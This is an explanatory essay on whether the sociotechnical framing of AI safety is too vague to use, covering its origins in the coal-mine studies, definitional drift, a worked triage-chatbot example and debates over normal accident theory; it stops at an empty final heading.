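# Is the sociotechnical view of AI safety too vague to use? Objections, replies and layered frameworks

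## What does it mean to call AI safety sociotechnical, and what do critics object to?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour their developers never intended. In much of this work, researchers test a trained model and change its training when they find something wrong. Many researchers think this focus on the model is too narrow. They say that whether an AI system does harm also depends on the people who use it, the organisation that runs it and the rules around it, so anyone judging its safety has to consider all of these together with the model.

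A sociotechnical system is people, organisations, rules and technology considered as one system, whose outcomes depend on how these parts interact. The sociotechnical view of AI safety is that analysis has to cover this whole system, not just the model. Critics find the view too vague to use. They say it is hard to test, gives engineers little to act on, and draws attention away from specific dangers. The word "sociotechnical" is much older than this debate and originally had a fairly definite meaning.

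### The coal studies

The term "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a British research body that studied groups and work. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981), a founder's account, describes the problems in Britain's recently nationalised coal mines in 1949. Productivity was not rising in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent. Previously, small groups had taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. The mechanised "longwall" method put large numbers of men on a long coal face, gave each man a single task and left the coordination to supervisors, who became coercive.

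Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found an exception on one seam, where the men had returned to small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, while keeping the machinery. Productivity was high and accidents were infrequent. Trist concluded that engineers could not design the equipment first and leave the "people cost" for someone else to repair. He proposed treating a workplace as a socio-technical system, in which both economic performance and job satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between the people and the equipment.

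The best evidence came afterwards from North West Durham, where Trist, Higgin and colleagues studied pits at several levels of mechanisation. They compared two coal faces with the same conditions, equipment and kind of crew. On one face, groups of 40 to 50 men divided the jobs among themselves. Output there was 25 percent higher, at lower cost, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. This is one matched pair, reported by people who had championed the idea, so the exact figure calls for some caution. Still, the comparison tested whether changing the organisation would change output when the equipment stayed the same, and the result could have gone against the idea.

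The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but did little with them. Trist recalls that a new divisional chairman in the East Midlands had already halted a related project. Management thought the project was a trial of a new cutting machine, considered a rival machine more promising, and saw no reason to continue.

### Five abstraction traps

Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, recount how the term spread from management studies into research on human-computer interaction and the sociology of science. In machine learning, the most influential statement of the sociotechnical view was a paper on fairness, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Programmers learn early to use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues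 accept that computing depends on abstraction, but argue that it goes wrong when the goal is social.

Their main example is the risk score that American courts use to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A designer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the score is only a recommendation to a judge. If the judge follows some recommendations and overrides others, the guarantee may no longer hold for the outcome that matters, which is how defendants are treated.

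Selbst and colleagues describe five abstraction traps, which are errors made by leaving out of a technical model the social context its goal depends on. The *framing trap* is failing to model the entire system over which the goal has to hold, as when a fairness guarantee leaves out the judge who uses the tool. The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for, such as a hiring algorithm in a bail court. The *formalism trap* is letting a formula stand for a concept like fairness, whose full meaning depends on procedure and context and is open to political dispute. The *ripple effect trap* is failing to see how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. For example, a court that starts to measure dangerousness may come to care less about rehabilitation. The *solutionism trap* is failing to recognise that the best answer may involve no technology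 at all.

The remedies come mostly from science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies shape their tools. To avoid the framing trap, Selbst and colleagues advise designers to count people and institutions as part of the system they model. They concede that including everyone would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so they recommend including at least one technical element and one social element. To avoid the portability trap, designers should document the intended uses and limits of their code. To avoid the formalism trap, they should ask whose problem a definition solves and who had no voice in choosing it, and they might give defence lawyers a formal way to contest a score. Pilot studies can catch some ripple effects early, such as by showing whether judges follow the recommendations. Selbst and colleagues suggest going through the traps in reverse order, starting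 with whether to build anything, and they allow for stopping at any point. They call their approach a process and put the word "solution" in quotation marks.

### How the idea entered AI safety

Two papers extended this line of thought to AI safety. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as a safety risk in a complex social setting, and that people have to deliberate about it. Dobbe later made a related case in a response to the International AI Safety Report. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, explicitly applied the five traps to AI safety. They credited the field with asking how a badly chosen objective could lead to catastrophe, but found that it considered society only when humanity's survival was at stake.

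In *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) made the claim that most people now associate with the sociotechnical view: "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI." Their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. When they wrote, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

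Official documents were using the word by then. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI, describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature". It classes all its characteristics of trustworthy AI as "socio-technical system attributes", even validity and reliability, which sound like plain engineering. NIST is now revising the framework and has listed tutorials on socio-technical approaches among the further resources it wants to see. The British government also used the word when it set out the purpose of its AI Safety Institute.

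Researchers have since tried to turn the slogan into a field. In November 2023, a meeting at Stanford brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and transparency (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), some of whom come from AI safety, proposed topics the two groups might work on together.

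These statements differ a good deal in strength, apart from the dispute over what "sociotechnical" means. According to NIST's framework, risks *can* emerge from the interplay of technology and society, which hardly anyone would deny. Chen and Metcalf go further and say that a technology's safety in the real world is *always* a product of both. Lazar and Nelson make a claim about remedies, that *only* a sociotechnical approach will truly limit the dangers. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the last, and a strong objection to one may not apply to another.

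### A chatbot that advises patients

To define the remaining terms, suppose a health service offers a chatbot that advises patients whether to seek medical care. A patient types in her symptoms, and the chatbot tells her to go to hospital now, see a doctor this week or stay at home.

*Model-level analysis* means testing or changing the trained model itself, apart from any particular use. Here the developer might give the model several hundred written cases, each with a full list of symptoms, and count how often its advice matches that of a panel of doctors. *System-level analysis* means studying the model together with its software, users, organisation and surroundings. Here someone has to recruit patients, watch what they type, ask how they understood the answer, and find out whether they went to the hospital.

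A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. One hazard here is that a patient with chest pain believes she can safely wait. No harm follows if the cause is a pulled muscle, or if her husband calls an ambulance anyway. The hazard can arise in several ways. The model may give bad advice even when she describes her symptoms completely, she may leave out the symptom that matters, or she may misread sound advice. The developer's written cases can reveal only the first of these problems.

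An *emergent property* is one that arises from the interaction of parts and cannot be read off any one part. Take 100 patients who need urgent care, and suppose that 70 of them mention the decisive symptom. The chatbot correctly sends 95 percent of those 70 to hospital and reassures everyone else. Of the patients it sends, 80 percent go. Then the number who get urgent care is

100 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 53.

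The model scores 95 percent on complete cases, but the service gets only 53 of the 100 patients to hospital. A perfect model would raise that number to 56. A simple software change, such as asking directly about the symptom, might get 90 of them to mention it, which would raise the number to 68. If every patient described everything and followed every instruction, the number would be 95, matching the model's test score. How much the model's score differs from the service's result is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from one use to the next.

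The *system boundary* separates what an analyst studies from what they leave out. Drawing it around the model gives an answer of 95 percent, while including the patients lowers that to 53 percent. A wider boundary might include the health service's decision to close its nurse telephone line because the chatbot is cheaper, and an even wider one would include the insurance rules that make some patients afraid of a hospital bill. Each expansion adds causes that may matter but makes the study slower and more expensive, and the definition of a sociotechnical system does not specify where to stop. Some researchers avoid choosing a single boundary by using a *layered framework*, which assigns questions and evidence to levels, from the model up to society.

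### Three objections

The case against the sociotechnical framing has no standard statement. Its arguments are scattered across essays, comments and papers, and some of the sharpest come from people who work within the sociotechnical tradition and want to improve it. Two of the three objections below are therefore reconstructions, at least in the form given here.

Critics doubt that any possible observation would count against the sociotechnical claim, which would make it unfalsifiable. Suppose the chatbot harms a patient who misread its advice. That seems to confirm that safety depends on people. If the model gave wrong advice instead, a defender can still point to the managers who released it too early and the regulator who let them, and count this case as confirmation too. If every accident has people somewhere in its history, no accident could count against the view. This argument is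 a reconstruction, though it draws partly on Chen and Metcalf, who favour the approach. They hold that technology and society are "inextricable", and complain that officials and companies use the word "sociotechnical" loosely or leave it undefined.

The second objection is that the sociotechnical view does not give actionable guidance. Advice is actionable if it names an action, someone able to take it, and a way to tell whether it worked. An engineer on the chatbot team may be told, correctly, that safety depends on trust, clinic hours and insurance, but she controls none of those things and still does not know what to do. Critics can quote Andrus and colleagues, who work within the sociotechnical approach and recommend the five traps to AI researchers, but add that awareness of them "does not provide the tools" for anticipating or understanding risks.

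The last objection, also a reconstruction, is that a wide remit dilutes attention. A safety team has limited people and hours, so if it must cover hospital finance and the politics of health care as well as the model's errors, each gets less time. The team may then neglect specific tests that would have prevented deaths, such as whether the chatbot recognises the signs of a stroke. A wide remit can also blur responsibility, since a developer who says that safety belongs to the whole system may mean that it is someone else's job. Chen and Metcalf suggest that some technologists have arguably done something similar, using the word "sociotechnical" to dismiss social difficulties that they don't consider part of an engineer's work.

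## Does the word "sociotechnical" have a settled meaning?

All of these objections are harder to judge if people mean different things by "sociotechnical". The word's meaning has changed a lot since the Tavistock coal studies, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it a trending word in AI, "often diluted from its origins".

In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) set out to find how researchers use the word "sociotechnical". The team works mainly at Delft University of Technology and includes Roel Dobbe, a co-author of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, so the criticism comes from inside the tradition. On 15 October 2024 they searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library with no date limit and found 1,525 articles. They were still screening these, first by title and abstract and then by full text, when they presented their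 first findings at a workshop in April 2025.

Mehrotra and colleagues judge that the terminology has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow", and they describe three ways of using it. In *instrumental* use, it mainly makes a technical product easier to sell or to defend to a regulator. Examples are a checklist that a team adds at the end of development, and company principles that acknowledge social concerns but have no mechanism behind them. *Implementation-oriented* use is a sincere attempt to change how people build AI, for instance by bringing those affected into the design or by auditing a system in its real setting. Those who try this struggle to turn abstract theory into working methods. In *critical* use, people turn the idea against technical research itself, asking whose knowledge counts and whose interests a system serves. The danger is that the theory becomes too insular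 to have much practical effect.

The preliminary findings support only part of that verdict. They don't include how many articles fall into each group, so the instrumental use could be the norm or rare. The groups also differ in why authors use the word, which is separate from what they mean by it. A vendor, a designer and a critic could all mean "people, rules and technology taken together" and use the phrase to sell, to build and to object. A short passage offers better evidence of a split in meaning. It notes that some scholars study how technology relates to the people involved, others how it relates to values or to institutions, and others try to cover several of these at once. The team also planned to record which elements each author includes, and whether the analysis stops at the individual, the organisation or society. Those results would bear most directly on the charge of vagueness,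 but they were not presented.

The full review does not seem to have appeared. ICAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) is a note by a Dutch consortium of AI labs on a session in New Delhi with the same title. It repeats the team's complaint almost word for word and mentions no finished study. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues did complete a review, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, but it covers how two AI ethics conferences treat trustworthiness.

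### Policymakers and companies

Chen and Metcalf, writing for the research institute Data & Society, found the word used just as loosely outside universities. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) did not define it, which they think understandable because the document's purpose was to promote principles. Others define the word as the interaction between technology and society, a definition Chen and Metcalf call "accurate, if banal". Research labs at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI apply it to some of their work. Teams working on responsible AI use it for harms caused by algorithms, and some people use it as the opposite of "techno-solutionism", the belief that social problems have simple technical fixes. Chen and Metcalf add that the imprecision is politically damaging, because it makes "sociotechnical" governance an easy target for people who see any concern about discrimination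 as hostile to innovation.

They reply that the word names an empirical method, which is to observe how a technology operates in its setting and treat technology and society as one unit. They insist that it is not a synonym for "messy" or "ethical", or a catch-all for whatever is too hard. For example, Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program that helps clinicians identify and treat sepsis, which is often deadly and hard to diagnose. Researchers who studied the program found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of handling it and interpreting its output, whereas the designers had planned around physicians. The researchers had to observe the program in use to learn this, and the practical consequence is that nurses should be trained too.

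"Sociotechnical" would be reasonably clear if it meant only this, but Chen and Metcalf also use it to cover two further claims. The first is about the world, that technology and society are inextricable. The second is about responsibility, that developers must answer for what happens after release. A researcher could spend a year with the nurses at Duke without coming to believe either claim.

### An attempt at precision, and a sign of drift

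Kudina and van de Poel (2024) offer a more exact account in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*. They quote an EU–US list of terms that describes AI as a sociotechnical system "constituted by diverse social, political, economic, cultural and technological factors", and ask what such a system is. They concede that researchers in workplace studies, systems engineering, philosophy and other fields understand the term differently. These researchers share only the idea that a wide range of social factors matters as well as the technology.

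Their own account draws on earlier work in the philosophy of technology. A system is a set of interrelated elements that function together to fulfil a shared goal. A sociotechnical system has three basic kinds of element: technologies, human agents and institutions. They use "institutions" to mean rules, not organisations, whether formal, like a law, or informal, like a habit. For AI, they add two kinds that van de Poel proposed in 2020. *Artificial agents* have no intentions but adapt to their surroundings by themselves. *Technical rules* regulate these agents much as institutions regulate people.

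The list works quite well as an inventory. For the chatbot that advises patients, the technologies include the patients' phones, and the human agents are the patients and the staff. The institutions include the billing rules and some patients' habit of not wanting to bother a doctor. A software filter that refers every mention of chest pain to a nurse would be a technical rule. The model is presumably an artificial agent, although if the developer stops training it before release, it adapts to a patient only within the conversation, and someone could argue that this is too little to count as one. An analyst who works through the list is at least unlikely to overlook the rules, which Kudina and van de Poel think research on human-computer interaction sometimes leaves out.

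The "shared goal" causes more trouble, because patients want to get well, the health service may want fewer visits, and the insurer wants fewer claims. Whoever picks the goal also decides who belongs to the system. The definition also doesn't fix the scale, as Kudina and van de Poel themselves make clear. "The banking system" can mean that of the world, a country, one bank or a single branch.

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) use the word in a very different sense in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, to name three attitudes to technology. *Sociotechnical dogmatism* is the belief that better technology will solve society's problems, and their leading example is the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. *Sociotechnical skepticism* focuses on the harm that technology does. *Sociotechnical pragmatism*, which they defend, means judging each system in its context and against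 the available alternatives.

Watson and colleagues use "sociotechnical dogmatist" to mean someone who expects the technology to be enough. A reader who knows the coal studies would expect nearly the reverse, someone who insists on studying the miners along with the machinery. Watson and colleagues note that the philosopher John Danaher calls the dogmatist's attitude "techno-optimism". They explain why they chose the nouns "dogmatism" and "skepticism", but not why they chose the adjective "sociotechnical". Elsewhere they use the adjective in its ordinary sense, writing that algorithms form part of larger sociotechnical systems. The article is still easy enough to follow because they define their labels.

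Two papers add to the evidence of drift by giving different meanings to the phrase "sociotechnical alignment". *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) uses the phrase to mean aligning whole sociotechnical systems, including institutions, with collective welfare. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) use it to mean aligning an AI's behaviour with society's expectations, such as being fair and respectful. A company might meet those expectations by retraining a model, whereas aligning a whole system with collective welfare could take new laws.

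### Three boundaries for one chatbot

These differences change what an analyst studies. Take again the 100 patients who need urgent care, 53 of whom reach hospital.

*You Can't Get There From Here* (2025) argues for rebuilding information science around sociotechnical systems and defines such a system as "the interaction between people and technology". By that definition, the system consists of the patients and the chatbot. An analyst would watch patients type and find that 30 of them leave out the decisive symptom.

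Kudina and van de Poel's definition also counts rules as part of the system. About 13 patients got the right advice but stayed at home. If they stayed because they feared the bill, the cause is an insurance rule, which is part of the system under this definition. An analyst using the narrower definition could record that they stayed at home, but would have no particular reason to read the insurer's terms.

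Chen and Metcalf go further and include the labour that goes into making a model. They describe how OpenAI, to limit toxic output from GPT-3, hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya whose workers had to label text about sexual abuse and violence. If the chatbot's developer did something similar, the harm to those workers counts in any assessment of the system. The outcomes for the 100 patients don't include that harm, and getting more of them to hospital would not reduce it.

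A longer definition can still be vague. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on risk evaluation, lists human operators, organisational structures, work processes and "the external environment", which could include insurers, workers in Kenya or the weather.

The three boundaries nest inside one another, so the three analysts do not contradict each other. Many useful words vary in scope like this. A biologist can call either a pond or a rainforest an ecosystem, as long as it is clear which one she is studying. The word "sociotechnical" causes problems when people use it in place of a specification. If a regulator demands a "sociotechnical assessment" of the chatbot, the developer can watch a few patients type, publish the results and truthfully say that it complied. Mehrotra and colleagues complain of this kind of superficial compliance, and think that the EU's AI Act has inadvertently encouraged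 it. A regulator could prevent this by listing the people and rules that the developer must examine, and would then hardly need the word.

### Are "alignment" and "AI safety" any clearer?

Defenders could answer that the rival terms are just as vague. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) likens "alignment" to the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier. Almost nobody objects to alignment in principle, but people share no definition of it specific enough to act on. "AI safety" is hardly more precise, since people dispute even which harms it covers, as Lazar and Nelson's title, *AI safety on whose terms?*, suggests.

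The best evidence for this reply comes from Dönmez and Falenska's completed review. They started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They kept papers that matched at least two of seven keywords and removed clusters on unrelated topics such as medicine and code. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and kept 281. For each paper, they noted what the researchers were trying to align, and the most common label was "underspecified". The annotators reported that papers varied substantially in how they used "values", "safety" and "fairness".

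The vagueness of these papers mostly doesn't count against the sociotechnical side, even though the reviewers classed them as work on *sociotechnical* alignment. "Sociotechnical" was only one of the seven keywords, so a paper could enter the set without it, and much of what the reviewers put in the category is ordinary work on training models from human preferences. A fairer objection is that the labels rest on titles and abstracts, and a paper may state its target further on. Still, when Dönmez and Falenska read part of the set closely, they found that authors often did not define the population whose values were at stake and seldom gave a theoretical reason for their choices.

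The defenders have their facts right, but their defence achieves little. It stops a critic from rejecting the sociotechnical view as vague while treating "alignment" as well defined, but it does not make "sociotechnical" any easier to use. The two words also differ in practice. As *The Empty Signifier Problem* points out, anyone who sets out to align a language model needs a measurable signal or data. In the review, 75 papers treat alignment as optimising a model, largely on data about people's preferences. Such ratings may be a poor stand-in for what is good, but readers can at least see what the researchers used. Training a model therefore gives "alignment" a definite meaning in each case, whereas nothing requires researchers to state the boundary of a sociotechnical study.

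### Vagueness in the problem itself

Dobbe and colleagues instead argue in *Hard Choices* that some of the vagueness lies in the question of what is safe, so better terminology would not remove it. They compare it to the puzzle of the heap. If you remove sand from a heap one grain at a time, nobody can say which grain's removal makes it stop being a heap. Philosophers disagree about why, and Dobbe and colleagues match each explanation to a school of thought about AI.

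*Epistemicists* think that a sharp cutoff exists and we just don't know where it is. A similar view in AI is the hope that a machine can learn what people want by observing their choices, which assumes there is a definite answer to find. *Ontic incomparabilists* think there is no objective reason to prefer one cutoff to another. Dobbe and colleagues connect this with the belief that human values are too varied for any single scheme, and that people must sometimes refuse a system outright. *Semantic indeterminists* think the cutoff depends on language, so a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it. Fairness research, with its many competing definitions, is an example of this in AI.

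Dobbe and colleagues find each approach incomplete. Learning from behaviour works badly where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would amount to surveillance. It is an open question whether refusal alone can lead to anything more just. When there are several definitions of fairness, someone still has to choose between them.

Their own argument depends on distinguishing two situations. In *normative uncertainty*, the system has yet to learn something that it needs in order to act well. In *normative indeterminacy*, people have no prior standard or consensus, so there is nothing yet to learn. Suppose the health service can choose between two settings for its chatbot. The cautious setting recognises 95 of every 100 urgent cases but also sends 300 people to hospital unnecessarily. The relaxed setting recognises 90 and sends 100 people unnecessarily. More testing would make these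 numbers more exact, but it would not show whether recognising five more urgent cases justifies 200 more unnecessary trips, which also lengthen the queue for everyone else.

Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Dobbe and colleagues call such decisions *hard choices*, in which the options matter to a similar degree but are not equal, and neither is better. They call for deliberation among the people affected and a channel for dissent, because an objection may reveal a value that the designers left out. Converting the cases and the trips into years of healthy life, as a health economist might suggest, would not settle the choice, because someone would first have to decide whether a year counts the same for everybody.

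This argument is good but limited, because a vague boundary still leaves some cases clear. A million grains make a heap, and a chatbot that tells a man with signs of a stroke to sleep it off is unsafe whatever a panel of patients decides. Deliberation also needs a boundary, since somebody must choose whom to invite. Dobbe and colleagues recognise this and describe a dilemma between including enough perspectives and arriving at requirements that a team can meet. They advise resolving in advance whatever would prevent the system from operating successfully and leaving the rest to those with a stake in it, but someone still has to judge which questions belong in each group.

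Vagueness in "safe" does not excuse vagueness in "sociotechnical" either, and Dobbe and colleagues do not treat it as an excuse. They complain that AI research lacks a robust sociotechnical vocabulary, and define some thirty terms before making their case. They also say deliberation should produce a *sociotechnical specification*, which states whom the system should serve, what it is for, and how to evaluate it and hold it to account. For the chatbot, patients and doctors might agree on the cautious setting provided that hospital waits stay under four hours, and ask for a yearly review of the billing rules. Another health service could reasonably decide otherwise. In either place, an engineer would know which setting to use and an inspector would know what to check.

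## Could any evidence show that the sociotechnical claim is wrong?

An inspector can check a chatbot against a specification because the chatbot might fail. Whether the sociotechnical view could fail a check depends on what its supporters mean by it, and people use the slogan "AI safety is sociotechnical" for at least four claims:

- People and organisations use AI, so it operates within society.
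- Safety is, by definition, a property of whole systems.
- Tests of a model alone will mislead people about the harm it does in use.
- Work on the model alone cannot produce safety.

That AI operates within society is a truism, and no observation could count against it. Problems arise when a writer goes straight from this truism to a stronger claim. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, opens with the fact that a human organisation deploys every AI system, then states that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a "high-reliability organization", meaning one that runs dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. The second statement does not follow from the first, because a simple physical cut-off might protect people even if the staff were mediocre. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against a writer who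 offers only the truism as support, but Dietterich also reviews research on such organisations.

The claim that safety belongs to whole systems is a definition. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses and calls it a property of the system, not of its components. Its best example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so their software shut off the engines too early. The lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines all met their specifications. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same view to AI.

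A definition cannot be false, though it can be unhelpful. The lander case is enough to show that an accident can happen when every part works as specified, but it does not show how often this happens. If 99 of every 100 AI accidents began with a plainly wrong answer from the model, Leveson and colleagues could keep their definition, but most of a safety budget should go to testing models.

By contrast, evidence could count against the claim about tests or the claim about remedies once someone specifies what counts as harm, how much harm is too much, and where the system is used.

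David Manheim asks for this kind of precision in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023). He compares AI models with a metal rod, which engineers rate for a certain load, temperature range and length of time. A rod that bends too far has failed. When people test an AI model, they usually work through known kinds of failure, without an agreed standard for what the model must never do or where people shouldn't use it. Manheim concludes that calling such a model safe is meaningless, and that a model released without a standard and clear limits on its use is unsafe.

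One reader replied that a rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. That seems right, so Manheim's last step goes too far. Without a standard, the model may or may not be dangerous, but calling it safe has no clear meaning. This weaker conclusion applies both to a developer who calls a chatbot safe and to a critic who maintains that tests of the chatbot alone are misleading. Each should say what result would show that they are wrong.

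### Two chatbots in two settings

Let *r*(*m*, *c*) be the harm rate of model *m* in context *c*, in harmful errors per 1,000 consultations. For the patient chatbot, an error might count as harmful if it delays urgently needed care by a day. Suppose a health service is choosing between models A and B. It could have a nurse review each answer before the patient sees it, or let patients use the chatbot alone at home. All the numbers here are invented.

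| | With nurse review | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Case one, model A | 2 | 10 |
| Case one, model B | 4 | 20 |
| Case two, model A | 2 | 20 |
| Case two, model B | 4 | 8 |

In case one, context matters a great deal, since either model does five times as much harm at home. But A is safer than B in both settings. The nurse catches four in five of the harmful errors, whichever model makes them, so the harm rate splits into two factors:

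*r*(*m*, *c*) = *e*(*m*) × *s*(*c*)

Here *e* is the number of harmful errors the model makes (10 for A, 20 for B), and *s* is the share of those errors that the setting doesn't catch (1 at home, 0.2 with a nurse). A developer who measured only *e*, in a laboratory, would still rank the two models correctly.

So in case one, the claim that model tests mislead is half right. A developer who published results from tests with a nurse checking the models' answers would badly understate the harm at home. If a regulator allowed at most 5 harmful errors per 1,000 consultations, both models would pass with a nurse and fail without one. But a buyer who only wanted to know which model is safer would not be misled.

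In case two, the ranking reverses. The nurse catches 18 of A's 20 errors but only 4 of B's 8, which leaves 2 from A and 4 from B. Perhaps A makes blatant mistakes, such as recommending an antacid for crushing chest pain, while B makes fewer but subtler ones. The share of errors that gets past the nurse now depends on the model too, so the harm rate no longer splits into two factors. A test that gives each model a single safety score can't rank them correctly for both settings, because A is safer with nurse review but B is safer at home.

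Averaging over the two settings doesn't fix the problem unless we know how often each occurs. If a fraction *p* of consultations take place at home, the overall rate is 2 + 18*p* for A and 4 + 4*p* for B. These are equal when *p* is one seventh. B is therefore safer for any health service with more than one in seven consultations at home, and that proportion depends on the service, not on either model.

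A defender of model tests could answer that the developer should run two tests, one with an imitation nurse. This would work if the developer knew the settings in advance and the imitation missed the same errors as a real nurse. But someone would have to watch real nurses to find that out, which is already a small system-level analysis.

A study comparing test rankings with harm in real use could refute the claim about tests. Researchers could rank 20 models, which make 190 pairs, by a standard test and measure the harm each model does when nurses use it and when people use it at home. If the test put only three pairs in the wrong order, the claim would be wrong about rankings for this use. If it got 80 pairs wrong, the test would be little better than chance. The critics would have to say beforehand how many wrong pairs they expect. The study would be expensive, since telling a harm rate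 of 2 per 1,000 from one of 4 per 1,000 takes roughly 12,000 consultations with each model. Researchers have begun to compare tests with real use on a smaller scale, and there is no reason to expect the same result in every setting.

Testing the claim about remedies requires a target. In the earlier example of 100 urgent patients, perfect advice would have raised the number reaching hospital from 53 to 56. Work on the model can therefore be enough if the health service is aiming for 55, but better advice alone can't reach a target of 80. If the developer also trained the model to ask about the missing symptom, so that 90 patients mentioned it, perfect advice would get 72 patients to hospital. Work on the model could then meet a target of 70, but only if such training counts as work on the model. Part of the dispute over whether safety can belong to a model is about what counts as work on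 it.

### Normal accident theory

Researchers who study industrial accidents have argued about the same problem for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarizes the theory. Some systems are *complex*, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, but an assembly line is not. Some systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning they have little slack and one failure quickly leads to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the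 safeguards. He called such accidents "normal", though they are rare, because they come from the nature of the system.

Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any of them separately. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by responding as they had been trained to. Over half the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some technologies of this kind, so it matters a good deal whether the theory is true.

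*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts Maas's 2018 argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have competing objectives and are racing one another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses Perrow and the researchers who answered him, and expresses hope that similar theories might someday take a quantitative form for AI.

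Critics object largely to the lack of a quantitative form. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are too ill-defined to make clear which accidents it covers. Leveson and colleagues complain that Perrow defines complexity and coupling vaguely, then gives a long and incomplete list of features that count as complex. He also rates whole industries at once, although two nuclear plants can have very different designs. Perrow himself admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. He called this a "possible circularity" and said the solution was to examine new systems with more rigorous concepts.

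Leveson and colleagues also compared Perrow's ratings with the historical record. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rated mining much lower, although it is dangerous. Some of this criticism is mistaken. Leveson and colleagues also cite accidents at chemical plants against him, but he puts chemical plants in his high-risk group. Nor did he claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have the most accidents of every kind. He thought most accidents happen because a component simply failed, and these are the usual kind in mines.

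But that defence makes the theory harder to test, because someone has to sort accidents into normal ones and mere component failures. Experts disagree even about the original example, Three Mile Island. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concluded that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because management failures readily explain it. In a later article, *Issues in safety science*, he wrote that the theory fails to explain any real accident.

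Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. First, however long a plant runs without a normal accident, one could still happen. Second, whether an accident counts as normal depends on how analysts define the system, and they can often define it to get either answer. The second reason applies equally to the sociotechnical view of AI, because its defenders can widen the system boundary after an accident.

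One of the two answers from Perrow's side was to test the theory with measurements. Frederick Wolf noted in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few tests since 1984, and carried one out. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he reported on 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. The availability of resources, which he associated with coupling, was significantly related to how often a refinery accidentally released hazardous substances. This shows that at least part of the theory can be tested against data that could contradict it. But the 2002 title overstates the result, because Hopkins could also have predicted that refineries short of resources would have more leaks. The result therefore does not favour Perrow's explanation over bad management.

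The other answer was to accept contrary evidence. Many people feared that computers would fail together at the start of the year 2000, and Perrow thought the result might be a worldwide normal accident. The failures that occurred stayed isolated. He credited the repairs made beforehand, but he also conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and suggested that the theory suits single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft. He therefore learned something about the theory's limits from an observation, which would be impossible if the theory were a pure truism.

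Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes how the wider debate stalled at an early stage but continued for decades, and lists critics' complaints about imprecise core concepts. One complaint is that people cite normal accident theory only to show that they know the literature.

### Causes that appear only after a disaster

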